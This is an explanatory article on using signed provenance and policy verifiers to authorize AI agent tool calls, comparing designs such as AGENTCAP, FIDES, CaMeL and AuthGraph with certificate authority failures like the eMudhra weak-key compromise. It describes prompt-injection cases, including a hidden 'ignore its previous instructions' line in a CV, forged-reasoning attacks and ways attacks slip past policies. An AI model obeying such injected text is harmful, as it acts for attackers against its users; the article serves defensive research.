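# Can signed provenance decide what AI agents may do? Lessons from certificate authority failures

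## Signatures, certificates and agents that act

Signed provenance is a proposed way to control AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, payments or code execution. An agent's action would run only if a valid digital signature traced it to someone entitled to order it. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data in the text they act on, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent has some chance of steering it. The appeal of a signature check is that its result does not depend on how the model interprets the text.

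The web has relied on signed statements of identity since the mid-1990s. Certificate authorities (CAs) sign statements about which cryptographic key belongs to which website, and browsers warn users away from sites whose statements fail the check. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, Zeltser traces this system to early work on certificate standards and to Netscape's introduction of encrypted connections in 1995. He says the original design assumed that CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would reject compromised certificates once they were withdrawn, and that the list of trusted authorities would stay stable. More than a decade of breaches and false certificates has tested all three assumptions, and that record is relevant to what signatures could do for agents.

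### What a signature proves

A signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which binds US federal agencies, sets out the procedure. In most of the approved schemes, the signer's software first uses a hash function to condense the message, whatever its length, into a short value of fixed length called the digest. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient's software computes the digest of the received message and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one digit of the message in transit, the digests differ and the check fails.

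A successful test indicates that someone holding the private key signed this message and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient can also show the signature to an outsider as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to disown the message. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, because signatures made with a stolen key are as valid as the owner's.

The test does not show whose key it is. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message with it and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. NIST therefore distinguishes verification, the mathematical test, from validation, which adds assurances that the signer's claimed identity is correct, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the signer possessed the private key when signing. Without the last assurance, someone could register another person's public key under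 his own name and claim to have written that person's messages.

A fully validated signature is no evidence that the message is true or that the signer was authorized to send it. If a junior clerk signs an order for a new headquarters, the signature will verify even though the clerk has no authority to place the order.

### How a browser checks a chain

Certificates link keys to names. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the format that the web uses. A certificate contains a public key, the name of its owner (for a website, the domain name), the name of the issuing CA, a serial number, and a start and end date. The CA signs all of this to vouch that the key and the name belong together. Under the standard, the CA may check this by making the applicant answer a cryptographic challenge,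 or it may rely on the applicant's own assertion.

The browser must also check the CA's signature, which requires the CA's public key. Browsers start with a limited number of these keys, called roots, in a list called the trust store. Most site certificates come from an intermediate, a CA key that a root or another intermediate has certified, so the browser has to follow the chain of certificates back to a key it already trusts.

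Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates automatically, publishes its chains. In one of them an intermediate named YR1 signs the website's certificate, a key named Root YR signs the certificate of YR1, and an older key, ISRG Root X1, signs the certificate of Root YR. The website's server sends the certificates along with its own, so that the browser need not go looking for them. A browser with ISRG Root X1 in its trust store then works down from the trusted end:

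1. It takes the public key of ISRG Root X1 from the trust store and tests the signature on Root YR's certificate.
2. It takes Root YR's public key from the certificate it has just accepted and tests the signature on YR1's certificate.
3. It takes YR1's public key and tests the signature on the website's certificate.

At every step the browser also checks that the certificate is within its validity dates, that the issuer has not revoked it (withdrawn it early), and that the issuer's name matches the name on the certificate above. Each certificate except the website's must carry a flag marking its holder as a CA. Without this requirement, any site owner could use an ordinary certificate to issue certificates for other people's sites. Finally, the browser checks that the domain name in the last certificate matches the address the user asked for, and the server proves that it holds the private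 key for that certificate.

Despite its name, Root YR sits in the middle of this chain because it relies on the older root's signature to be trusted until browsers include it. Let's Encrypt created it in September 2025, in a ceremony that produced two roots and six intermediates, according to Gable (2025) in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*. In August 2026 the organisation still listed the new roots as awaiting inclusion in trust stores. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and uses the intermediates to issue certificates each day. The intermediates expire in 2028, while Root YR's certificate is valid for twenty years.

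The mathematics of signatures doesn't determine which keys are roots. A root signs its own certificate, which proves nothing about who owns it. Cooper and colleagues treat the root as an input to the checking procedure, delivered to the software by some trustworthy route outside that procedure, and they call the choice of root "a matter of policy". Chrome's policy is set by a root program, which Google defines as the governance structure that sets requirements and security reviews for its list of trusted roots. Members of Chrome's security team run the program. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that Chrome uses its own list on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and ChromeOS but not on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent it. One piece of software can therefore accept a certificate that another rejects, even when every signature is valid.

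### Why agents confuse orders and data

An agent runs in a loop. A developer writes standing instructions and a list of tools, and a user gives a task. The model then produces text, which may include a tool call. A tool call requests one action and gives its arguments, such as a payment with an account number and an amount. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The developer's instructions, the user's task, the emails and web pages the agent has opened and the model's own earlier reasoning are all in one stream of text, and all of them influence what the model produces next.

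Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where a malicious user types the text into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the text arrives through an outside source such as a poisoned email and the user may be an innocent victim. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a typical indirect case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

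Databases once had what looks like the same problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this. The developer writes the command in advance and sends the user's input through a separate slot, and the database never interprets anything in that slot as a command. David C argues that language models have no such slot, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf.

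Developers use special markers to show which passages in a model's input come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether those markers determine how a model internally represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations.

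They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in which they had relabelled everything, including the model's own reasoning, as text from the user. The style of the writing overrode the label, and the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own thoughts and 2% of coming from the user.

Ye and colleagues also turned this into an attack by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests, which succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%. The models date from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The mechanism is the more important finding, because an attacker who cannot choose the label can always choose the style.

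*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that even better training cannot prevent every attack on models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not limit how rare successful attacks can become, nor does it rule out perfect prevention where separation is enforced. Ordinary computers also keep code and data in one memory, and they rely on enforcement from outside the program to keep the two apart. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful in practice but "do not create a hard security boundary". The stronger options it lists include external policy engines that decide which content may authorize an action.

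Signed provenance is one of these external checks. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) argues for it with the example of an agent that reads the sentence "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials." This could be a legitimate step in the work or an attacker's insertion, and only its origin distinguishes the two. The paper therefore proposes replacing guesses about intent with "deterministic authority verification." Similarly, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets the model propose any tool call, but a separate component decides whether the call is authorized.

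### An invoice with the wrong account number

Suppose a company's finance manager signs the instruction "pay this month's supplier invoices". An agent with access to the company's mailbox and payment system starts to carry it out. One email contains an invoice from a real supplier, for goods the company received and in the right amount, but a fraudster has changed the bank details. The agent reads the invoice and requests a payment to the fraudster's account.

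The fraudster may also have added a prompt injection, perhaps a hidden line telling the agent to skip the comparison with the supplier's details on file, but the fraud does not need one. The account number is data, so an agent that never mistook data for a command could still copy the false number into a payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao discuss a similar case, in which a payment has a legitimate purpose but its recipient appears only in untrusted content.

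In everyday use, calling a message "verified" can confuse four different properties. Authentication establishes who issued an instruction, for example by checking that its signature matches the finance manager's key. Integrity means that nobody has altered the message, such as by changing "this month's invoices" to "this year's". Authorization concerns what a party may do. The company lets its finance manager order supplier payments but doesn't let an intern do so, even if the intern's signature is genuine. Provenance is the history of where something came from. In this case, the task came from the manager, but the account number came from an emailed attachment.

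A message can have some of these properties and lack others. If the fraudster signed the email with a key certified for a domain they own, the email would be authentic and intact, and its provenance would be clear, but it would carry no authority to move the company's money.

### The argument for signed provenance

Put a verifier between the agent and its tools. For each tool call the verifier receives the signed records that are supposed to justify it. It follows the signatures back to a root that the company has chosen to trust, and then applies fixed rules, meaning rules that a program can evaluate without interpreting any text: a spending limit, an expiry date, a list of permitted tools. It never consults the language model. The argument that such a verifier is enough has five premises:

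1. Only the named party can use the signing key.
2. The issuer certified the right party.
3. Issuers withdraw bad credentials, and verifiers stop accepting them, in time.
4. The signer had the authority to give the order, and passed on no more authority than it had.
5. What the signer signed settles which actions are permitted.

The conclusion is that a verifier which checks only signatures and fixed rules will allow only authorized actions. It does not address how much legitimate work the verifier blocks by mistake. Even a useless verifier that refused every payment would satisfy the conclusion.

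The premises build on one another, each letting the verifier infer more than the mathematical check alone shows. That check shows only that the signature on the payment instruction matches some public key. To conclude that the key's owner signed, the verifier must assume that nobody else can use the private key. A thief with a copy of the key, or malicious software on the manager's laptop, could produce a signature that passes the same check.

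Owning a key does not show who the owner is. A certificate links the key to the finance manager, and that link is only as reliable as the issuer's check on who requested the certificate. If the issuer gave the fraudster a certificate in the manager's name, the fraudster could keep signing payment instructions as the manager without stealing a key.

A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued. Cooper and colleagues list ordinary reasons it can become invalid before it expires: the holder changes name, an employee leaves the organisation, or someone compromises the private key. Suppose the manager resigned last week. Her certificate does not expire for months, and every signature in the chain is still mathematically correct. The verifier will keep accepting her orders until someone withdraws the certificate and the verifier receives notice of the withdrawal.

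From those three premises, the verifier knows that the present finance manager signed the instruction. It does not know whether she was entitled to sign it, because a certificate that ties her name to a key need not mention payments. The manager gives some of her authority to the agent, which may hand part of the task to a second agent. Each handover is a delegation, and the argument holds only if every delegation obeys attenuation, the rule that a grant can be narrower than its source but never wider. If the manager may approve payments up to €50,000 but the second agent receives a grant for €500,000, the delegations have created authority that nobody had, even though every signature is valid.

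The verifier must still connect the instruction to the tool call. The manager signed five words, which don't include an account number. The verifier must determine from those words and its fixed rules whether she ordered this particular payment to this particular account. If the words leave that open, someone or something has to interpret them, and the decision no longer rests on signatures and fixed rules alone.

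## How signed provenance can decide what an agent may do

A verifier placed between an agent and its tools must allow or refuse every tool call. Under provenance-based authorization, that decision depends on where the call and its contents came from. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) treats authorization as a relation between a particular agent, a concrete request, the context in which the agent makes it, and the policy the request must satisfy. The agent's identity or a delegated credential establishes only part of that relation. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule about origins. It defines an action as admissible if the user or the organisation running the agent has authorized its operation and target. The action's other arguments may also come from material the agent has read.

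Combining the two gives an exact definition. The verifier permits a request only if the records attached to it establish that:

1. someone entitled to do so authorized this kind of operation;
2. each argument that the policy protects, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a source that the policy accepts for that argument; and
3. the request meets the policy's other conditions at that moment, such as a spending limit or an expiry date.

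In signed provenance, these records are signed statements that lead back to a trusted root. The software running the agent can instead keep the records unsigned in its own memory, as several well-tested defences against prompt injection do. Comparing the two approaches is the easiest way to see how much of the protection comes from the signatures.

### Instructions, grants and software

One option is to sign the instruction itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that gives each user a secret key and accepts a message only with a code computed from the message and that key. The gateway then ties the user to the session and requires the agent's software to repeat the message's identifier on every tool call. The code is a keyed hash, not a digital signature. It would not prove to an outsider that the user sent the message, because the gateway holds the same key and could have produced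 the code itself. The identifier links a tool call to the user's latest message but doesn't show that the user wanted the call, since a call provoked by an injection would have the same identifier.

A grant of authority is a signed statement that a party may do certain things within limits, such as make payments of up to €50,000 until Friday. *Mandato* (2026) traces such grants to capability systems, in which an unforgeable token is itself the permission, and to macaroons, which are web tokens with restrictions attached. Its signed mandates fill a gap in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. MCP supports OAuth, the web's usual protocol for letting one application act on a user's account at another, but otherwise leaves authorization policy to implementers.

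Publishers can also sign the software an agent loads, including skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. The signature identifies the publisher and reveals any later changes, though a malicious package can have a valid signature.

Model vendors currently offer a more limited form of signing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning passages its models produce so that its own servers can recognise them when a developer sends them back. The signature lets Anthropic check that nobody has altered a passage, but it doesn't prove to outside parties where an action came from.

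In the invoice example, the finance manager could sign the instruction, the company could sign a grant that lets the agent pay suppliers, and a publisher could sign the skill that reads invoices. All three signatures could be valid even if the account number came from an unsigned email.

### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao sign instructions and attach a grant to each one. Their system covers the prompts an agent writes for itself as well as the user's. If a user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent may write a further prompt to search a report for revenue figures, and the system records the second prompt as derived from the first. Every prompt has the form

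P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

where *text* is the instruction, *id* identifies it, *parent* points to the prompt it came from, *policy* lists what it permits, and σ is the signature. To compute σ, the software hashes the other four fields with some metadata and signs the digest with the agent's private key. A task then runs as follows:

1. When the user starts the task, the software creates a root prompt, which has no parent. Its policy combines the user's permissions, the organisation's rules and any restrictions the user has added.
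2. When the agent derives a new prompt, the software copies in the text, identifier and signature of both the parent and the root. The root preserves the user's original request. Because each prompt stores only these two ancestors, the record stays the same size however long the chain grows.
3. The software computes the new prompt's policy from the policies of the parent, the tool and the organisation.
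4. At the tool, an enforcement point looks up the caller's public key in a registry and checks the signature on the call. It combines the policies again, and refuses the call if the resource is on the denied list or missing from the allowed list.

A policy consists of an allowed set, a denied set and constraints. To combine policies, the software intersects the allowed sets, unites the denied sets and keeps the strictest constraint of each kind:

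allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

Suppose the manager's root prompt allows the mailbox, supplier payments and payroll, with a limit of €50,000. The payment tool allows supplier payments and payroll. The organisation allows this agent the mailbox and supplier payments, with a limit of €20,000. A prompt derived from the root prompt to call the payment tool can then authorise only supplier payments of up to €20,000.

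The paper's main theorem, monotonic restriction, follows from this construction. Let π(P) be the set of operations that the policy of prompt P permits. In a chain P₀ → P₁ → … → Pₙ, for any i < j,

π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ).

A child's policy never allows more than its parent's, because it is an intersection that includes the parent's policy, and an intersection is never larger than any of the sets in it. For the same reason, a resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step.

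The theorem does not prove that the root policy was right, or that the user wanted a particular action the policy permits. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 spending cap. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, the cap does not entitle it to pay $499, but that payment would still satisfy monotonic restriction at every step. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions", and they call writing policies the biggest limitation.

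The signatures also protect less against prompt injection than the term "authenticated prompt" suggests. The software uses the agent's own key to sign every prompt the agent derives. If a planted sentence leads the model to look for passwords, the software will sign the resulting prompt too, and its lineage will lead back to a genuine user request, so only the policy can stop it. In one of the paper's worked attacks, a document contains an instruction to search a file called credentials.txt. The system blocks the search because the root policy denies every resource with "credential" in its name.

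### Authenticated context

An attacker may also tamper with the agent's stored history, for instance by inserting a line that makes the user an administrator. Rajagopalan and Rao bind each history, which they call the context, to one user or agent and number its states. Every signed tool call includes the current number. The enforcement point rejects a call whose number does not match, so an attacker cannot record a valid call and resend it later.

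After each call, the software also updates a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here Hₙ is the digest of the history so far, σ is the signature on the call, *result* is what the tool returned, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Each digest depends on the one before, so inserting, deleting or changing an entry changes every later digest. The context can also store attestations, such as a signed record that an earlier step removed personal data, and a tool can require one before it runs.

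The chain protects a result only after it enters the history. If the fraudster changed the account number before the email arrived, the software hashes the false number, and the chain will later prove only that the number hasn't changed since it was recorded.

The paper reports 100% detection with no false positives and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack: injection, obfuscation, semantic drift (rewording a forbidden request), context poisoning, tool chaining and replay. This is weak evidence because the authors chose the attacks themselves, list one representative example per category and do not state how many attacks they ran. They promise full evaluation details "upon acceptance". Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends, and Rao works at ROOST.tools. The defence against semantic drift relies on a model that scores how far a prompt has moved from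 the original request, so the detection figure does not measure signatures and fixed rules alone.

### AGENTCAP's short-lived permits

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their design, AGENTCAP, more thoroughly. A policy engine outside the model examines each proposed tool call. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed capability, a permit for one agent to take one action on one resource in one session for a declared purpose. The permit has an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A separate gateway forwards the call to the tool only after checking that the signature is valid, the permit has calls remaining, and the call matches the permit.

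Permits can be narrow. In the sample banking policy, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold a valid permit to check the balance, and must declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment. The model supplies this declaration, so it isn't evidence of good intentions, but it prevents the agent from using a permit for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

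The policy also protects the recipient. Its author marks the user's task and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. As the agent works, AGENTCAP records which sources each value came through. It rejects a protected argument, such as the recipient, if only untrusted sources support it. A value in a malicious email can still pass if it also appears in a trusted source.

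AGENTCAP was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work. The test included 949 attacked cases. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time without AGENTCAP and 5.1% with it. With the newer GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4. AGENTCAP also lowered the success rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

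The remaining attacks succeeded without breaking any signatures. Some were meant only to make the model write something, which no check on tool calls can stop. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect, or planted a value in a field that the policy had not labelled.

The authors ran each condition only once and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. They also wrote the policies before running the evaluation, using the tool descriptions and the benchmark's list of user tasks. A company that cannot list its employees' future requests would find it harder to write a policy that is both safe and usable.

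AGENTCAP is also only partly an example of signed provenance. The signature carries the engine's decision to the gateway, but the user's instruction enters the system as unsigned text that the policy treats as trusted. The test of where an argument came from relies on labels that the software keeps internally.

In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) offers more direct evidence that the policy matters most. His system also checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the decision. He offered a $5,000 bounty and let people attack the system. Under a permissive policy, they manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts.

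### Provenance without signatures

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), tracks origins without signing anything. It labels each piece of data, in the simplest case as "trusted" or "untrusted". When the software combines data with different labels, the result takes the less trusted one. A model's output takes the least trusted label of anything the model has read. Under a strict policy, an agent that reads one outside email can therefore no longer take any consequential action.

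To avoid that, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planner can still use a tool to send a variable's contents to someone without seeing them. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no access to tools, and can restrict the answer to a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, which a policy may allow.

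In the FIDES paper's AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. But when nobody was attacking, FIDES with policy checks completed only 50% of tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four environments, compared with 84% for the basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 61%.

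*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps untrusted data out of the planner's view. CaMeL writes its plan as code before the agent reads anything untrusted, then restricts which data can reach which tools.

A more permissive design lets the agent read everything and compares its actions with an independent plan. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes one such system, AuthGraph. One model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It produces a graph of the expected tool calls and specifies where each important argument may come from. Another model builds a graph of what the agent actually did. A checker compares the two graphs, searching the original tool results for each argument, and passes unclear cases to a model for a decision.

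In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has planted a fake flight code in a hotel listing. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The checker does not find the fake code in those search results, so it blocks the booking. AuthGraph does not provide the deterministic guarantee that fixed rules can, because models draw up the plan and judge the doubtful cases.

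The table below compares these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence and then with it.

| Design | How it tracks origins | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | Labels, with signed permits | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81% → 78% | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| FIDES | Labels and hidden variables | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% | Costa and colleagues |
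| CaMeL | Plan fixed in advance, with data-flow rules | 40% → 0% | 79% → 53% | Wang and colleagues |
| AuthGraph | Comparison of two graphs | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | Wang and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different sets of attacks and the CaMeL figures come from a competing system's paper. GPT-4o is also an old model. Even so, the two systems that stopped every attack in the table use no signatures.

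The trade-off between safety and usefulness was starker on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues found that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. AuthGraph completed 51% of tasks, compared with 53% for an undefended agent, and 2% of attacks against AuthGraph succeeded.

### The changed account number

These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent obeys a planted command. AgentDojo has a task close to the invoice case, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. But as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, the injected text overwrites the details needed for the payment, so the agent cannot complete the task. The task therefore doesn't test whether an agent would pay a plausible bill with one altered number.

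The manager's instruction, "pay this month's supplier invoices", also leaves a lot for the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request left the most open, compared with 13.9% when it specified everything.

Under its sample banking policy, AGENTCAP would stop the fraud. The agent reads the email and requests a payment to the fraudster's account, declaring that it is paying a bill. The policy permits that purpose, and the agent has already checked the balance. The engine then looks for support for the account number. The number is not in the manager's five words, and its only source is an email, which the policy labels as untrusted, so the engine issues no permit.

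An honest invoice would fail in the same way if the supplier's account number had reached the company only by email. To pay anyone, the company would have to mark some other source as trusted, such as its own register of suppliers' bank details. AGENTCAP would then accept the number on the register and reject the altered one, so the protection depends on the company keeping that register accurate. If the policy had left the recipient unprotected, the engine would have signed a valid permit to pay the fraudster.

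The refusal would also lower the agent's trust score, which AGENTCAP starts at 0.8 and cuts by 30% whenever the engine denies a request. One blocked invoice would reduce the score to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires to send money. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay another supplier.

FIDES would handle the same email differently. Suppose a mail filter has already put the month's invoices in one folder, so the planner can find them without reading any emails. The planner retrieves the invoices, and FIDES hides their contents in variables. An isolated model extracts the account number and the amount into two more variables, both labelled untrusted. The planner then requests a payment using those variables. It chose this action based only on the manager's instruction, so the choice is labelled trusted.

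In the FIDES evaluation, the policy for sending money checked only that label, not the labels on the arguments, so FIDES would pay the fraudster. The planner did what the manager asked, so no injection has occurred. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires every argument to be trusted. It would block this payment, but also every legitimate payment whose details came from an email.

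The signed design stops the fraud because its policy protects the recipient, not because it is signed. The unsigned design lets the fraud through because its policy lacks that protection. A company could swap the two settings without adding or removing any signatures.

Wang and colleagues explain why such cases are hard for any system of this kind. When a user tells an agent to take a value from a document, an honest run and an attacked run can have the same sequence of tools and the same kind of source for every argument. A checker that examines only those features cannot tell the two runs apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the user has chosen to trust the document, so authorization has not been violated, and they leave such cases out of their reported results. Their definition of authorization is consistent, but it would not help the company that lost the money.

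### Between machines and companies

Signatures become more useful when the verifier cannot see where a value came from. Sharma and colleagues designed their system, PAuth, for agents that carry information between independent servers. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs the text of the task, and each bank independently translates it into a rule for the calls it should expect. A language model does this once, before the agent starts work, and everything after that is deterministic.

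Citi then reports a balance of $1,200 and signs a statement that ties the number to the query that produced it. The agent passes the statement to Chase with a request to pay $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, then confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and that the requested payment is a quarter of the balance. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user for explicit approval. Chase needs Citi's signature because it cannot look inside Citi's systems and would otherwise have to rely on the agent for the balance, and PAuth assumes that the agent may be compromised.

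The PAuth evaluation used 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed arguments, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. When the tasks specified everything, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 calls. The results were the same whether the tools ran as functions sharing memory in one process or as separate servers exchanging signed values over a network. In a single process that the company controls, the software can record which function returned a value without a signature. A signature there mainly helps if someone may tamper with the memory, or if an outside auditor will later want proof.

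Much of the testing so far therefore comes from the setting where signatures matter least. AGENTCAP's evaluation covers agents and tools under one administration, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list delegation between independently run agents and servers as future work.

PAuth alone would not settle the invoice case. As originally worded, 29 of the 100 tasks referred to a file or left some value open, and PAuth prompted the user. It would likewise prompt the finance manager to approve or reject paying a specific sum to a specific account. She could catch the fraud if she compared the account number with the supplier's details on file. If she approved it from habit, the payment would go through with her explicit consent.

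A signature from the supplier would help more. If the supplier signed each invoice, including the account number, any later change to the bank details would invalidate the signature, and the company's verifier could reject the invoice without asking anyone. The company would need the supplier's public key and some assurance that the key belonged to the supplier. The fraudster would then have to steal the supplier's private key or persuade a certificate issuer to certify a false public key in the supplier's name.

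## How certificate authorities lose keys and certify the wrong party

The invoice fraudster's two remaining options, a stolen key and a false certificate, both have precedents on the web. The worst cases happened inside certificate authorities (CAs), because someone who can sign with a CA's key can issue certificates for any website, while someone who steals a website's key can impersonate only that website. A single such failure makes the first two premises false at once, because an outsider is using the CA's key and the resulting certificates name the wrong parties.

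### Eight private keys below 256

On 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne told Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Indian CA eMudhra that eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were compromised. The incident page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) includes the proof, which is the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" signed by Wayne with each of the eight private keys. Six of the intermediates could issue website certificates, and the other two could certify software publishers.

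Nobody had broken into eMudhra. In the kind of cryptography it used, a private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is

Q = d × G

where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that everyone shares, and the multiplication means adding G to itself *d* times under the curve's own rules. Going from *d* to Q is easy. Going back from Q to *d* is supposed to be impractical, but only if *d* is a random number of the proper size. On the P-384 curve, which eMudhra used, that means a number of up to 116 digits.

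eMudhra's eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes how to recover them. A program computes 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and stops when the result matches the public key in the certificate. It needs at most 255 steps, and Helme's laptop recovered all eight keys in under a second. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, adds that, according to Helme, an AI agent later repeated the work from a single prompt.

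The certificates looked normal because the public key for *d* = 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes the usual structural checks. Helme notes that the only way to discover the weakness is to try guessing the key. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, cites a public statement by eMudhra that the flaw had gone undetected in two independent audits.

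### The key ceremony of April 2025

CAs create their important keys in a key ceremony, in which staff follow a prepared script and record each step. The keys normally stay inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the private key. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes eMudhra's preliminary explanation of what went wrong at its ceremony on 30 April 2025.

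Some of eMudhra's customers required their data to stay in a particular region, so the company planned to copy the new keys to data centres in the United States and Europe. To rehearse the copying, staff added a step to the ceremony. The script encrypted each new private key for transport, decrypted it and loaded it back into the hardware module, which left each CA with two keys under the same label. The originals were sound, but a flaw in the code had replaced the reloaded copies with the tiny numbers, and eMudhra's staff used these copies to request the certificates. eMudhra's root signed the resulting certificates. Sectigo, a larger CA, received the same requests and issued its own certificates, so the weak keys had certificates that chained to the roots of two companies.

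eMudhra had a warning within a month. An incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025) records that on 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists with invalid signatures for six of its intermediates. Sectigo noticed and wrote to eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined the message, and the company identified the problem only on 6 June, after Sectigo had written again. According to shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, eMudhra now says it had signed those lists with the strong keys. The signatures failed because the certificates contained the weak public keys. eMudhra signed the lists again with the weak keys, the error went away, and the private keys remained guessable for another sixteen months.

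The exact fault in the script was still unexplained when Hochstein wrote on 1 November. eMudhra had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and the public case file, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

A company that issues credentials to its own agents could make the same mistake more easily. In AGENTCAP, a policy engine signs a short-lived permit for each approved tool call. If its signing key were 4, anyone who saw the public key could sign a permit to pay any account, and the signature would pass the gateway's check. Payment permits last only 30 seconds, but the forger could sign a new one whenever he needed it.

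### Who was exposed, and for how long

Browser makers reacted quickly. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, records that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) puts the researcher's first report about two hours earlier, at 18:05, and eMudhra's acknowledgement at 21:28. The blocks then followed in this order:

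| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Chrome | Blocked the intermediates through its own revocation list |
| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Firefox | Finished blocking them through Mozilla's list |
| 18 October, by 09:38 UTC | eMudhra | Marked its eight certificates as revoked |
| 19 October | Apple | Began blocking the twelve website-issuing certificates |
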